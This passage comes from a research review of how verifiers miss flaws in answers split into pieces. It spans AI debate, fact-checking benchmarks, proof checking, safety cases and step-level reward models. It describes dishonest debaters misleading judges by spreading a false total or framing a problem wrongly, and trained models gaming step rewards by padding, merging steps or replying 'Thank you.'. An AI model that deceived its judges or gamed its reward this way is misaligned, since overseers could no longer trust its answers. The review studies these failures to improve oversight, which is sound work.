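- If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater quotes this and challenges the step from more displacement to spilling water.
- If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink but escapes.
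- If it answers at random, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. A copy that gives each answer half the time will give both within ten questions with probability 99.8 per cent.
- If it refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question, and then quotes the refusal as evasion.

In theory, cross-examination lets a judge settle harder problems than debate alone allows, but the team's proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In practice, the mechanism looked promising in several of the team's examples. It also depends on the honest debater knowing in advance how the other will answer, so that it can choose the right part to challenge. Barnes and colleagues assume this because the debaters are copies of one model, and Barnes told Filan that they would also share activations, the model's internal state as it runs. Two models from different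 companies wouldn't have this knowledge of each other. The team also worried that training might be unstable, since each debater would gain by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. A sufficiently evasive debater might defeat the mechanism.

The rules also let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. A dishonest debater can use this too. If an honest copy words its answer badly one time in twenty, asking ten times will produce at least one bad answer about 40 per cent of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would prevent this, but the judge would have more to read.

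People can't make copies of themselves, so the team needed substitutes. One was to go back to where the disputed word first appeared whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. The other was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement, but the team had not tested this when it published the writeup.

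A checker could use this idea without an opposing debater. Before testing any piece, it would show several fresh copies of the answering model the answer up to the word in question and ask each what the word means. If the definitions matched, the word's meaning would at least be fixed, and the checker could substitute the definition into every piece and into the glue claim.

### True claims in a wrong framework

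A car drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. A model claims that the car's average speed was 45 km/h and gives three pieces: the outward speed was 30, the return speed was 60, and the mean of 30 and 60 is 45. All three are true, no part of the journey is missing, and no word changes its meaning. But the car took two hours out and one hour back, so it covered 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. The model split the journey by distance, but an average speed weights each part by the time it took.

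The checker can expose the flaw by writing out the rule behind the split, "the average speed is the mean of the speeds on the two legs", and trying it on an extreme case. If the car went out at 60 km/h and returned at 1 km/h, the rule would give 30.5 km/h, but the journey would take 61 hours and average about 2 km/h. The checker can also work out the answer by another method and compare the results.

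Barnes and colleagues report that dishonest debaters at OpenAI often broke a problem down wrongly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling case of this kind and the honest one could only attack it than when the honest debater made a case. In the early free-text debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question did not reliably find the right answer. These are the team's impressions of its own debates, with no count of how often framing decided the result.

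The team responded by having both debaters present their own arguments at the same time, and then having each attack the other's. The judge therefore sees at least two ways of dividing the problem. In the car example, the honest debater would start from total distance and total time, without having to explain first what is wrong with averaging speeds.

This left a gap in the rules, which Barnes and Christiano describe in their 2020 update. Each round of debate pursued one claim from the previous round. If all the dishonest debater's claims were true, the honest debater could pursue any of them and never reach the flaw. So the team added to every round the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can pursue this question like any other claim and argue that the listed claims don't support the conclusion.

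The extra question effectively adds the glue claim to the list of pieces. It would also help against the missing van and the missing zero. But the argument over the glue claim consists of further claims with a glue claim of their own, so the question helps only if the debaters eventually reach something the judge can settle. The opponent must also be able to explain what is wrong with the framework, and Barnes and Christiano found no fix for long arguments in which neither debater can locate the flaw.

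An opponent may not be enough to expose a flaw, even when both sides know all the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models debate a detective story that both have in full, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each opens with preselected facts that favour its side, without interpreting them or accusing anyone, and the arguments and rebuttals come afterwards. A list of true facts can make an innocent suspect look guilty, and the paper concludes, as its title states, that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safeguard. The opponent can supply the facts that the list leaves out, but by then the judge has learned the story from the other side's selection. A judge could reduce this effect by reading the story first.

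### A claim that no piece covers

Suppose an answer reads: "The treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community was signed in 1951 by six countries and is still in force." The split has one piece for the date and one for the number of countries. Both pieces are true, but the treaty expired in 2002. The checker can catch this by striking out every part of the answer that some piece covers and reading what is left, which here is "and is still in force".

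Striking out is less reliable for small qualifications. Suppose an answer says that according to a 1990 guidebook the museum is free, and the piece reads "the museum is free". The piece has dropped the source and its date. Metropolitansky and Larson consider it too subjective to judge whether a piece keeps "enough" context, and propose testing whether the omission affects the verdict. The checker restores the missing context, looks up evidence for both versions and compares the results. The omission matters only if restoring the context changes the verdict. Here it does, because the guidebook confirms the full claim while the museum's current price list contradicts the shortened one. If the piece had dropped only the colour of the guidebook's cover, both versions would get the same verdict.

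The verdict can change because the two versions lead to different evidence, as here, or because the same evidence bears on them differently. The test roughly doubles the lookup work, and someone must first guess what context might be missing. It checks one piece at a time, so it won't catch an assertion, such as "still in force," that never became a piece.

### Small errors that add up

A shop orders forty items at 12.49 pounds each. A model argues that the order comes to less than 490 pounds. It splits the argument into forty pieces, each pricing one item at about 12 pounds, and adds them up to 480. Every piece is a fair approximation, but the order comes to 499.60. The flaw shows up if each piece includes its margin of error and the glue claim adds the margins up. Rounding to the nearest pound can be out by 50 pence, so forty items can be out by 20 pounds, and the pieces show only that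 the total lies between 460 and 500.

Honest rounding rarely produces a total error near that limit. If the forty prices had ended in random numbers of pence, some errors would have gone up and others down, and they would typically have added up to about two pounds. An author who chooses what to approximate can make all the errors go the same way, so the checker should also look at their direction and be suspicious if they all favour the answer.

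Barnes and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can spread a false total over many pieces. Two debaters know how many numbers in a long range have some property, but they can only estimate the count for most parts of the range. If the dishonest debater claims 8 more than the true count, he can split the range in half and raise his estimate for each half by about 4, then split each half and raise the quarters by about 2, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 short ranges, of which roughly eight contain a miscount of one. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong but cannot tell which half to challenge. If she picks at random each time, she has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending up at a miscount. Counting all 1,024 short ranges would expose the lie, but the debate was meant to avoid that work.

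*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies small deviations that leave the verdict correct. In the form of debate it analyses, one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the other may dispute a report. The judge then estimates the disputed probability from samples and rules against the reporting debater if the estimate differs from the report by at least a fixed margin. The margin is at most 1/600 when small errors at each step change the final result by no more than their own size, and it is narrower when the result is more sensitive to those errors.

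A debater can lean every report slightly in one direction, stay within the margin and still win. Holland and colleagues show that the pattern of leaning can give the judge information about an unrelated question, and that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An answer can therefore be correct while its pieces push the reader towards a view on something else. Holland and colleagues propose comparing the reports with the samples over a run of consecutive rounds to reveal a small lean in one direction. This adds work for the judge and limits only this way of passing information.

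### A hard inference inside one large step

The expression n² + n + 41 gives the primes 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A model lists these four results as separate pieces and adds a fifth, "Clearly, the same holds for every larger n." A checker who tries a few more values will find more primes, because the pattern continues up to n = 39. At n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

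The fifth piece contains almost the whole argument, and spot checks are a poor way to test it. It is better to ask the author to split the piece further, until the checker can settle each part directly. An author who has a proof can do this. Here there is no proof, and the request reveals this without anyone having to check as far as n = 40. Splitting further makes a true answer take longer, so the checker has to decide how small a step is small enough.

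*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) lists both faults in this example among the typical errors in models' proofs: drawing a universal conclusion from a few special cases, and relying on intuition or the word "obvious" instead of a justification. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had judges grade models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and found that the models tended to treat critical steps as trivial. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, while human competitors usually know whether they have. These were early-2025 models, and Kong and colleagues report that stronger models now make fewer reasoning errors in their own proofs but still overlook many such errors when checking somebody else's.

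A gap is easy to see in a formal proof. Lean's placeholder "sorry", like EasyCrypt's "admit", lets an author skip the proof of a step. *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of theorems in mathematical analysis, found that models deliberately inserted it to get past large logical leaps. Unfinished proofs were Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common failure on the harder problems, with 80 instances. Such a proof cannot pass, since a program can search for the placeholder and reject the file. In prose, an author can skip a step with the word "clearly", and the checker has to stop and ask for the missing steps. An author can also gain from merging small steps into large ones, if the checker then has less time for each small step.

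### Sound text that misleads

A split can pass all these checks and still leave the reader with a false belief. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses fact-checkers in which a language model translates sentences into logical formulas and a program tests whether the formulas follow from verified facts. People don't interpret sentences by logic alone. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up by 10 per cent. Each sentence on the left follows logically from it.

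| Sentence that passes | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or for some other European countries will go up | Tariffs for other countries may go up |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will go up | If interest rates do fall, they won't |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up | It is also possible that they won't |

The verified fact does not support the inferences on the right. Chan and colleagues take these patterns from research on how people reason and how they interpret what others say.

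The problem affects splits less than it may seem to. All the sentences on the left are true, so a checker who accepts one as the root of an answer has not made a false pass. The reader makes the mistake afterwards, by concluding more than the root states. A false pass occurs when two checkers read the same piece differently. Suppose the root is "tariffs for Germany may go up" and the piece beneath it is "tariffs for France or Germany will go up". A logic program passes the piece because tariffs for France will go up. A person judging the glue claim takes the piece to mean that Germany might be affected, and passes that claim too. The word "or" has changed meaning at the step boundary, as "between" did with the primes. One checker should judge both the piece and the glue claim on one stated reading, such as "at least one of the two countries, and perhaps only France".

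Chan and colleagues suggest "claim expansion" to check the inferences that readers draw for themselves. A language model lists the conclusions people would probably draw from a sentence, the logic program tests each one, and the sentence's score is the share that pass. They did not test this method, and they note that the model may list irrelevant conclusions or reproduce social biases. Because the score is an average, one badly misleading inference among ten would lower it only to 0.9.

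A stricter rule that rejected a sentence for one unsupported inference would reject too much. If a central bank may raise interest rates, people reasonably conclude that it also may not, even though this doesn't follow from logic alone. Chan and colleagues also consider showing users the logical derivation and letting them decide, but doubt that many would read it or spot the problem. A short list of the unsupported inferences, in ordinary words, would take less effort to read than a derivation and would avoid the averaging.

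## How often do checkers miss a flaw in how the pieces connect?

A checker can miss a bad connection between pieces because nobody asked about it, or because the connection is hard to judge. When not asked about connections, fact-checkers do no better than chance at telling a true story from one that puts the same events in the wrong order. When people or models are asked to judge the connection, they miss between 4 per cent and more than half of the flawed answers, depending on the material and how strict the pass mark is.

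None of the experiments varies who made the split, so none can show whether checkers miss more flaws when an untrusted author makes it. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested fact-checkers that split texts they hadn't written. In Ought's experiment the person arguing for a claim chose its split, and in the tests on proofs the author of the proof usually divided it into steps. The experiments also differ in their tasks, checkers and pass marks, so a difference between two of their miss rates can't be attributed to who made the split. A direct test would give the same checkers the same answers, split by different authors.

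### True events in the wrong order

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A text that puts the outing first makes it look as if Amy provoked the violence. Every event happened, so a fact-checker that looks up each one separately passes them all. The false claim is about the order of events, which the text implies only through the order of its sentences. A checker can catch it by listing the events in the order the text gives them and comparing that list with the source.

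Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 such cases into a benchmark called MontageLie. They started from literary texts and transcripts of television series, about 4,200 words long on average, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then produced the false versions in stages:

1. The model breaks the summary into a chronological list of separate events, with names in place of pronouns.
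2. A program shuffles the list by a set amount, measured as the share of all pairs of events that end up in the wrong order. There are four levels, from easy (80 to 90 per cent of pairs reversed) to extreme (5 to 15 per cent). A list of five events has ten pairs, so the easy level reverses eight or nine of them and the extreme level only one.
3. The model writes the story one event at a time. Each time, the prompt states that the new event happened after everything written so far. When the model got the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the order.
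4. The model rewrites the true summary and each false one in another narrative style, such as flashback, without changing the meaning. This tests whether an evaluator mistakes an unusual telling for a lie.

Two people reviewed 200 of the false stories. At every level, they judged that at least 96 per cent had changed the meaning and at least 98 per cent had kept the events intact.

The evaluators score how well each text matches its source. The figures below are AUC scores, which give the percentage chance that an evaluator scores a true summary above a false one, so random scoring would get 50.

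| Evaluator | What it looks at | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single facts | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| SummaC-ZS | Single sentences | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with the source | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 66 | 59 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 69 | 59 | 64 |
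| DoveScore | Single facts and their order | 69 | 58 | 65 |

FActScore gave nearly every text a high score, whether the text was true or false. It used GPT-4o mini here, which scored 64 when it read the whole text and 50 when it saw one fact at a time. The prompts also differed, but splitting the text probably caused most of the drop, because it discards the order of the facts. A stronger model would presumably score above 64 on whole texts, but it could not do better on single facts, because a single fact doesn't show what came before it.

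Zheng and colleagues' remedy is DoveScore, which separates facts about events from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks every fact against the source. It then puts the events that passed into two lists, one in the source's order and one in the order the text gives, and measures how far the lists agree:

DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (agreement in order) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are correct)

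α is the share of all the facts that are events, so a text with eight events and two descriptive facts has an α of 0.8. If all ten facts are correct and the events are in the right order, the text scores 1. With 85 per cent of the event pairs reversed it scores 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.32, and with 10 per cent reversed it scores 0.92. FActScore would give all three versions 1. But a true summary can also fall to 0.92 if the model misplaces an event or two, which may be why DoveScore reaches only 58 at the extreme level. On average, DoveScore beats the best of the older split-based methods by about eight points, but it beats GPT-4o mini reading the whole text by only one.

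DoveScore also tests for only one kind of bad connection, the one the benchmark was built around. It would pass the invoice without the monitor, because order doesn't matter there. The false stories are all in English and were written by one model, and human propaganda may look different.

### People judging one step at a time

In its film-review experiment, Ought asked its judges about the connection between the pieces. The expert who wrote each root claim thought it was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. A full tree had subclaims under the root claim, quotations from the review under each subclaim, and a second expert's rebuttal quotations.

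The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Each judge saw one step and not the review. In 49 of the 207 steps, one per tree, judges did the glue check, rating how likely the root claim was "assuming all of the subclaims are true". In the other 158, they rated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations.

Judges who saw only the root claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both, and when they had to choose they got 20 of 51 right. They did better with the full trees, by an amount that depended on how Ought combined their answers. For each step, Ought ranked the judges' estimates, took the one at a chosen percentile and compared it with a threshold. A tree passed only if all its steps did.

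| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | False claims passed (of 25) | True claims passed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 23% | 1 | 10 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 1 | 9 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 8 | 12 |
| Median | 75% | 4 | 6 |

The first row is the setting that Ought chose as best, with a precision of 0.91 (10 of the 11 claims that passed were true) and a recall of 0.42 (10 of the 24 true claims passed). The counts in the other rows follow from the precision and recall that Ought reports. The median rule passes more false claims than the first row and fewer true ones. The judges disagreed widely, and most steps got an average above 50 per cent even when the claim was false, so taking the median hid a flaw that a single judge noticed, whereas using the lowest estimate gives each judge a veto.

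Ought picked the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, so its figure of one false pass in 25 is biased low. Even without that bias, one failure in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent. The experiment also couldn't show that full trees beat a simpler version with quotations directly under the root claim.

Ought studied the errors at the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold, and found nine false passes (one more than its reported precision implies for that setting). In eight, judges did not notice that some evidence was missing. Eight involved steps that were too complicated, and most trees had both problems.

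One false root claim, in simplified form, was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connects the excitement with the politics, although together the subclaims seem to support the root claim. A judge could find the gap by imagining a reviewer who notes the politics but loves the film for its artistry. All four subclaims would be true of that reviewer, but the root claim would be false.

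The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and the review contains no line about a missing reason. Ought suggested allowing claims as rebuttals, such as "none of these subclaims shows that the reviewer was glad about the politics", but did not test this.

Other false passes occurred lower in the tree. Judges accepted that a film was about high-school activists because quotations from the review called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, and a judge with access to the rest of the review could have caught the mistake. Ought doesn't give separate error rates for the glue check and the quotation check, so the eight cases of missing evidence can't all be counted as failures of the glue check.

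The same setting rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In eight of those cases, the expert's mistakes in writing the claim or the tree contributed. In six, the evidence was indirect. For example, two paragraphs of description might together make a film sound innovative even though no short quotation from them does.

The results may also understate what a skilled dishonest author could do. Ought's staff wrote the trees and chose claims that suited trees of this size. Ought notes that they may also have been worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones.

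### Missing steps in written proofs

A proof can be incomplete even if every step is correct. Experts reviewed 137 proofs that people wrote during the user studies for *LeanSide*. Of the 81 defective proofs, 57 contained a wrong step and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. A checker who looked only for wrong steps would have passed those 24, nearly a third of the defective proofs. The system uses Lean to test whether the steps finish the proof, and it rarely passed a defective one. But it also marked as defective 15 of the 56 proofs that the experts judged correct, four of them for being incomplete.

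Language models without a proof assistant miss many more gaps. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports a test of a checker with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 97 flawed proofs. In 57 per cent of these, the flaw was an incomplete chain of logic. The model caught 43 per cent of such proofs before special training and 57 per cent afterwards. On the 15 or so proofs that relied on unjustified assumptions, its catch rate rose from 53 to 62 per cent.

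Larger models also miss gaps. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted about 27 per cent of the invalid proofs in their set of 888. Of the 112 it accepted, 74 had reasoning errors, which include unjustified leaps and circular arguments but also miscalculations. Another 25 had structural errors, meaning incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps. Kong and colleagues conclude that models struggle with faults that require checking the whole argument. When they counted only rejections for which the model gave a sound reason, the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell from 73 to 55 per cent.

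GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission, such as a routine step, as a serious gap. Because it was too lenient about some gaps and too strict about others, a stricter pass mark alone would not fix both errors.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a gap. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels the first unjustified step as an error, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, an older benchmark, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. A checker that flags every unexplained step will therefore do well by LeanPRM's standard but badly by ProcessBench's, which makes detection rates from different benchmarks hard to compare.

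*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict standard that also counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. Experts labelled 1,860 steps that three leading models of 2025 had written for olympiad problems, and marked 780 as wrong. The weaker checkers accepted almost every step. The two scores reported for Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, imply that it accepted about 90 per cent of the wrong steps.

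Two errors that another open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted show what such misses look like:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality holds at one point and then treated it as holding everywhere. Testing a second point would expose the leap.
- Claude Sonnet 4 divided the numbers that are not even integers into cases, but left out those just above an even integer. Trying 2.2, which fits none of the cases, would reveal this.

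### Asking more than once

Ought's veto rule also helps a little when the checkers are models. Kong and colleagues trained a checker, had it judge each proof eight times, and accepted the proof only if all eight verdicts were positive. On 94 proofs unseen in training, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 77 to 85 per cent, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81 to 79 per cent. If the eight verdicts had been independent, fewer than one in five valid proofs would have been accepted, and almost no invalid ones. The model evidently gives much the same verdict each time, so the repeated checks reject few additional valid proofs but also miss many of the same flaws.

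Pandit and colleagues found no real improvement from taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts by a small open model, gpt-oss-20B. Letting the model reason for longer before each verdict raised its score, which balances its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, from 60 to 71. Ought's judges were different people who disagreed a good deal, and the lowest estimate in such a group carries more information than a repeat verdict from the same model.

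### When the parts are right and the relation is wrong

A checker may miss a flaw because it overlooks the relevant facts or because it fails to put them together. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *When Verification Fails*. They wrote claims whose most obvious part is supported but which also contain a less obvious, false part. A made-up example is the claim that a drug "cut pain by 12 points on average, and by more in women than in men". The trial report gives the 12-point average, along with average pain scores before and after treatment of 60 and 50 for women and 58 and 44 for men. Pain fell by 10 points in women and 14 in men, so the claim is false, but the checker has to do two subtractions to find out.

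All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims, in which a number or a name is wrong. The drop ranged from 2 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell by 2 to 5 points on each kind of evidence (clinical trial reports, tables and charts). Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate fell from 87 to 61 per cent on charts, so it accepted nearly four in ten of these claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell less, but it also rejected almost half of the true claims about charts.

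Liu and colleagues then gave the models extra help. A list of the relevant single facts made no consistent difference. Statements of how those facts combine, such as "pain fell by 10 points in women and 14 in men", helped somewhat. When the models also got the overall conclusions, they came close to perfect on text and tables, but by then they mostly just had to compare the claim with the conclusion. This suggests that writing out the glue claims helps a checker more than listing the pieces. However, the statements in this experiment were correct. An untrusted author could write false ones, and the checker would have to redo the subtractions to catch them.

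Having the checker split the claim did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every subclaim and accept the claim only if the evidence supported all of them, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. They describe this as a change in the model's threshold, not its ability to reason.

Models do much better when the premises are short and explicit. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) took medical definitions from SNOMED CT, a formal vocabulary of clinical terms, and put them into ordinary language. The researchers removed one to four of the definitions needed for a conclusion and asked models whether the rest were enough. The models scored about 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms. In this kind of task it is clear what would be enough, whereas Ought's judges had to work out for themselves what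 evidence would show why a reviewer was glad.

If the relation between the pieces is arithmetic, a program can check it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed company data. VeriFin passes the sums to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. For claims in general, the survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth.

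### Safety arguments

Engineers have looked for such flaws in safety cases, which argue that a system is safe to operate. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and concluded that fallacies occurred with significant frequency and that the same kinds recurred. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes fallacies in safety cases as often subtle, implicit and hard to identify. One kind, the sufficiency fallacy, is a claim with too little evidence to support it, as in the argument about the film banned in China, which is missing a reason.

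AI developers now write safety cases too, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on one in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. The reviewers found an incomplete root claim, poorly defined terms and missing side warrants, which serve the same purpose as glue claims. Two reviewers examined every element of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work.

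Two careful readers can evidently find glue claims that the authors left out. Nobody knows how many flaws these readers or Greenwell and colleagues missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety case. Measuring a miss rate would require safety cases with known flaws planted in them.

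## Do models learn to exploit control over the split?

Small language models trained on mathematics problems do learn to exploit control over the split. In two sets of training runs from 2025, the reward combined ratings of the separate steps in a solution. Depending on how it combined them, the models padded their solutions with extra steps, packed a whole solution into one step, or stopped solving the problems. Fact-checking scores have a similar weakness, but the evidence for it comes from models that researchers had taught to pad.

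### What each aggregation rule rewards

In step-level reward, the checker is a scoring model, often called a process reward model. It reads a problem and a solution and rates each step, for example with the probability that the step is correct. An aggregation rule combines the ratings into a reward, and training makes high-reward solutions more likely. The answering model sets the step boundaries, often by leaving a blank line, so it also controls how many ratings the rule combines.

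Suppose one of a solution's four steps is wrong, and the scoring model gives 1 to a true step and 0 to a wrong one. The author can add six trivial true steps, such as "12 is an even number". The table compares this padded solution with an honest one of ten true steps, each rated 0.97 because scoring models are rarely certain.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one wrong | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
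| The same, with six trivial true steps | 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten true steps, each rated 0.97 | 9.7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| The same ten steps merged into one, rated 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The sum rewards length so strongly that the padded wrong solution scores nearly as high as the honest one. Padding also raises the mean, but it does not affect the minimum or the product. Deleting the steps one at a time exposes the padding here, as it did with the invoice.

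Taking the product of the step scores tends to give longer honest solutions lower scores, so it rewards an author for merging steps. Merging can also raise the score under the other rules. If two consecutive steps out of ten are wrong, the mean is 0.8, but merging them into one step raises it to 0.89. Under the minimum, an honest author also gains by merging, because fewer steps give the scoring model fewer chances to underrate a true one. The checker can undo a merge by splitting the solution again by its own rule and rating those pieces.

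A sum can also penalize longer solutions if the ratings are negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Each step rated 0.97 lowers the total by about 0.03, so a solution with fewer steps gets a higher total at that rating.

### Three ways to stop solving the problem

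Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a scoring model on PRM800K, a large set of human judgments of reasoning steps. They then used its ratings to train models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems. A program treated every double line break as a step boundary.

The usual method credits each step with its own rating plus the ratings of all later steps. In one wrong nine-step solution, the first three steps planned the work and the other six carried it out. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the other six all received negative credits, including two that the scoring model had rated highly. Training on such credits makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to calculate.

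With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80 the model averaged about 30 per cent on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 per cent before training. Cheng and colleagues found three kinds of reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task) across their runs.

A model asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never computed anything. Each step is sensible advice, but a checker can catch the failure by looking for the final number, which is missing.

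With one version of the baseline, the model learned to avoid double line breaks, so that even a very long solution counted as a single step. The baseline is the amount that training subtracts from the reward so that only better-than-average solutions gain. This version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step, which favored solutions with fewer steps. Suppose each solution to a problem earns 0.6 in total, and the average is 0.2 per step. A one-step solution keeps 0.4, a three-step solution keeps nothing, and a six-step solution ends at −0.6.

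In one such solution, the model had to find the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It placed the corners at coordinates that made one of the equal sides 32 long, and got √545 instead of 30. A checker can find the error by calculating the side lengths from the coordinates, but in a one-step solution the choice of coordinates isn't rated separately. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive by setting the baseline per token (a short chunk of text), so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

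Finally, the model wrote no steps and answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The scoring model rates each step from the text before it and can't tell that nothing will follow, so it gave these replies high ratings. Comparing the reply with the question reveals the problem immediately.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' main remedy credits each step up to the worst one with the worst rating, and later steps with nothing. In the nine-step example, this made every step less likely, and the first wrong step most of all. They implement the rule by multiplying each rating *r* by a weight that grows as the rating falls:

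weight of step *i* = exp(−*rᵢ*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(−*rⱼ*/*T*) over all steps *j*

The temperature *T* sets how closely the total follows the minimum. At a temperature of 1, the six trivial steps in the first table would still raise the wrong solution's reward from 0.52 to 0.77. At 0.1, which worked best of the three values the team tried, both rewards are close to zero.

With this rule, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3 per cent when trained only on the scoring model's ratings, compared with 48.3 per cent for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Both scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't show what happened later. At update 270, the scoring model's reward rose while the reward for correct answers, which the team recorded but did not use in training, fell sharply. This happened in every run that relied on the scoring model alone,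 because a response like "Thank you." has no wrong step to lower its minimum rating.

Adding a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems helped more. Training was stable and the model reached 53.3 per cent, but this remedy works only if the trainers already have the answers to some problems.

Even known answers did not prevent every collapse. In a run that doubled the weight of the step ratings, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The team tried counting repetitive solutions as wrong, but the model then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the test for repeated text could not detect because it did not compare meanings.

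### More steps or fewer, depending on the formula

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models added steps under one reward and removed them under another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that marks its steps with tags. Their scoring model explains and judges each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
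| Verdict on the whole solution, with no rules about format | Append an unrelated problem it could solve |
| 60 per cent overall verdict, 40 per cent share of steps judged correct | Write more steps |
| Overall verdict, credited only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it | Write more steps |
| Overall verdict blended with step verdicts, each divided by the number of steps | Write one step |

Under the 60/40 reward, the model solved one number problem in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Converting two numbers to ordinary notation took two steps in the early solution and nine in the later one. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, so the padding did not hide a flaw in this case.

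The 60/40 reward could encourage padding even though padding adds little to it. Adding six trivial steps to the four-step wrong solution would raise the step part of its reward only from 0.30 to 0.36, while a favourable overall verdict is worth 0.6. But the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all 16 get the same overall verdict, even tiny differences in the share of correct steps decide which solutions it reinforces.

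The third reward led to even faster growth. The scoring model had trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so nearly every step in a solution with a favourable verdict kept its credit. Padding made the scoring model less accurate, and changing the aggregation rule cannot fix this. Planting a known error in a long solution would show whether the scoring model still finds it.

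The fourth reward instead encouraged fewer steps. If a solution has ten true steps, each is worth a tenth of a point, and the text of the last step gets credit for only that tenth. If the whole solution is one step, all its text gets the full point. The scoring model still divided that single step into parts, but the formula used the answering model's count of one, so only the verdict on the first part counted. That part was usually judged correct, so an error in a later part could go unpunished. Using the verdicts on all the parts would fix this.

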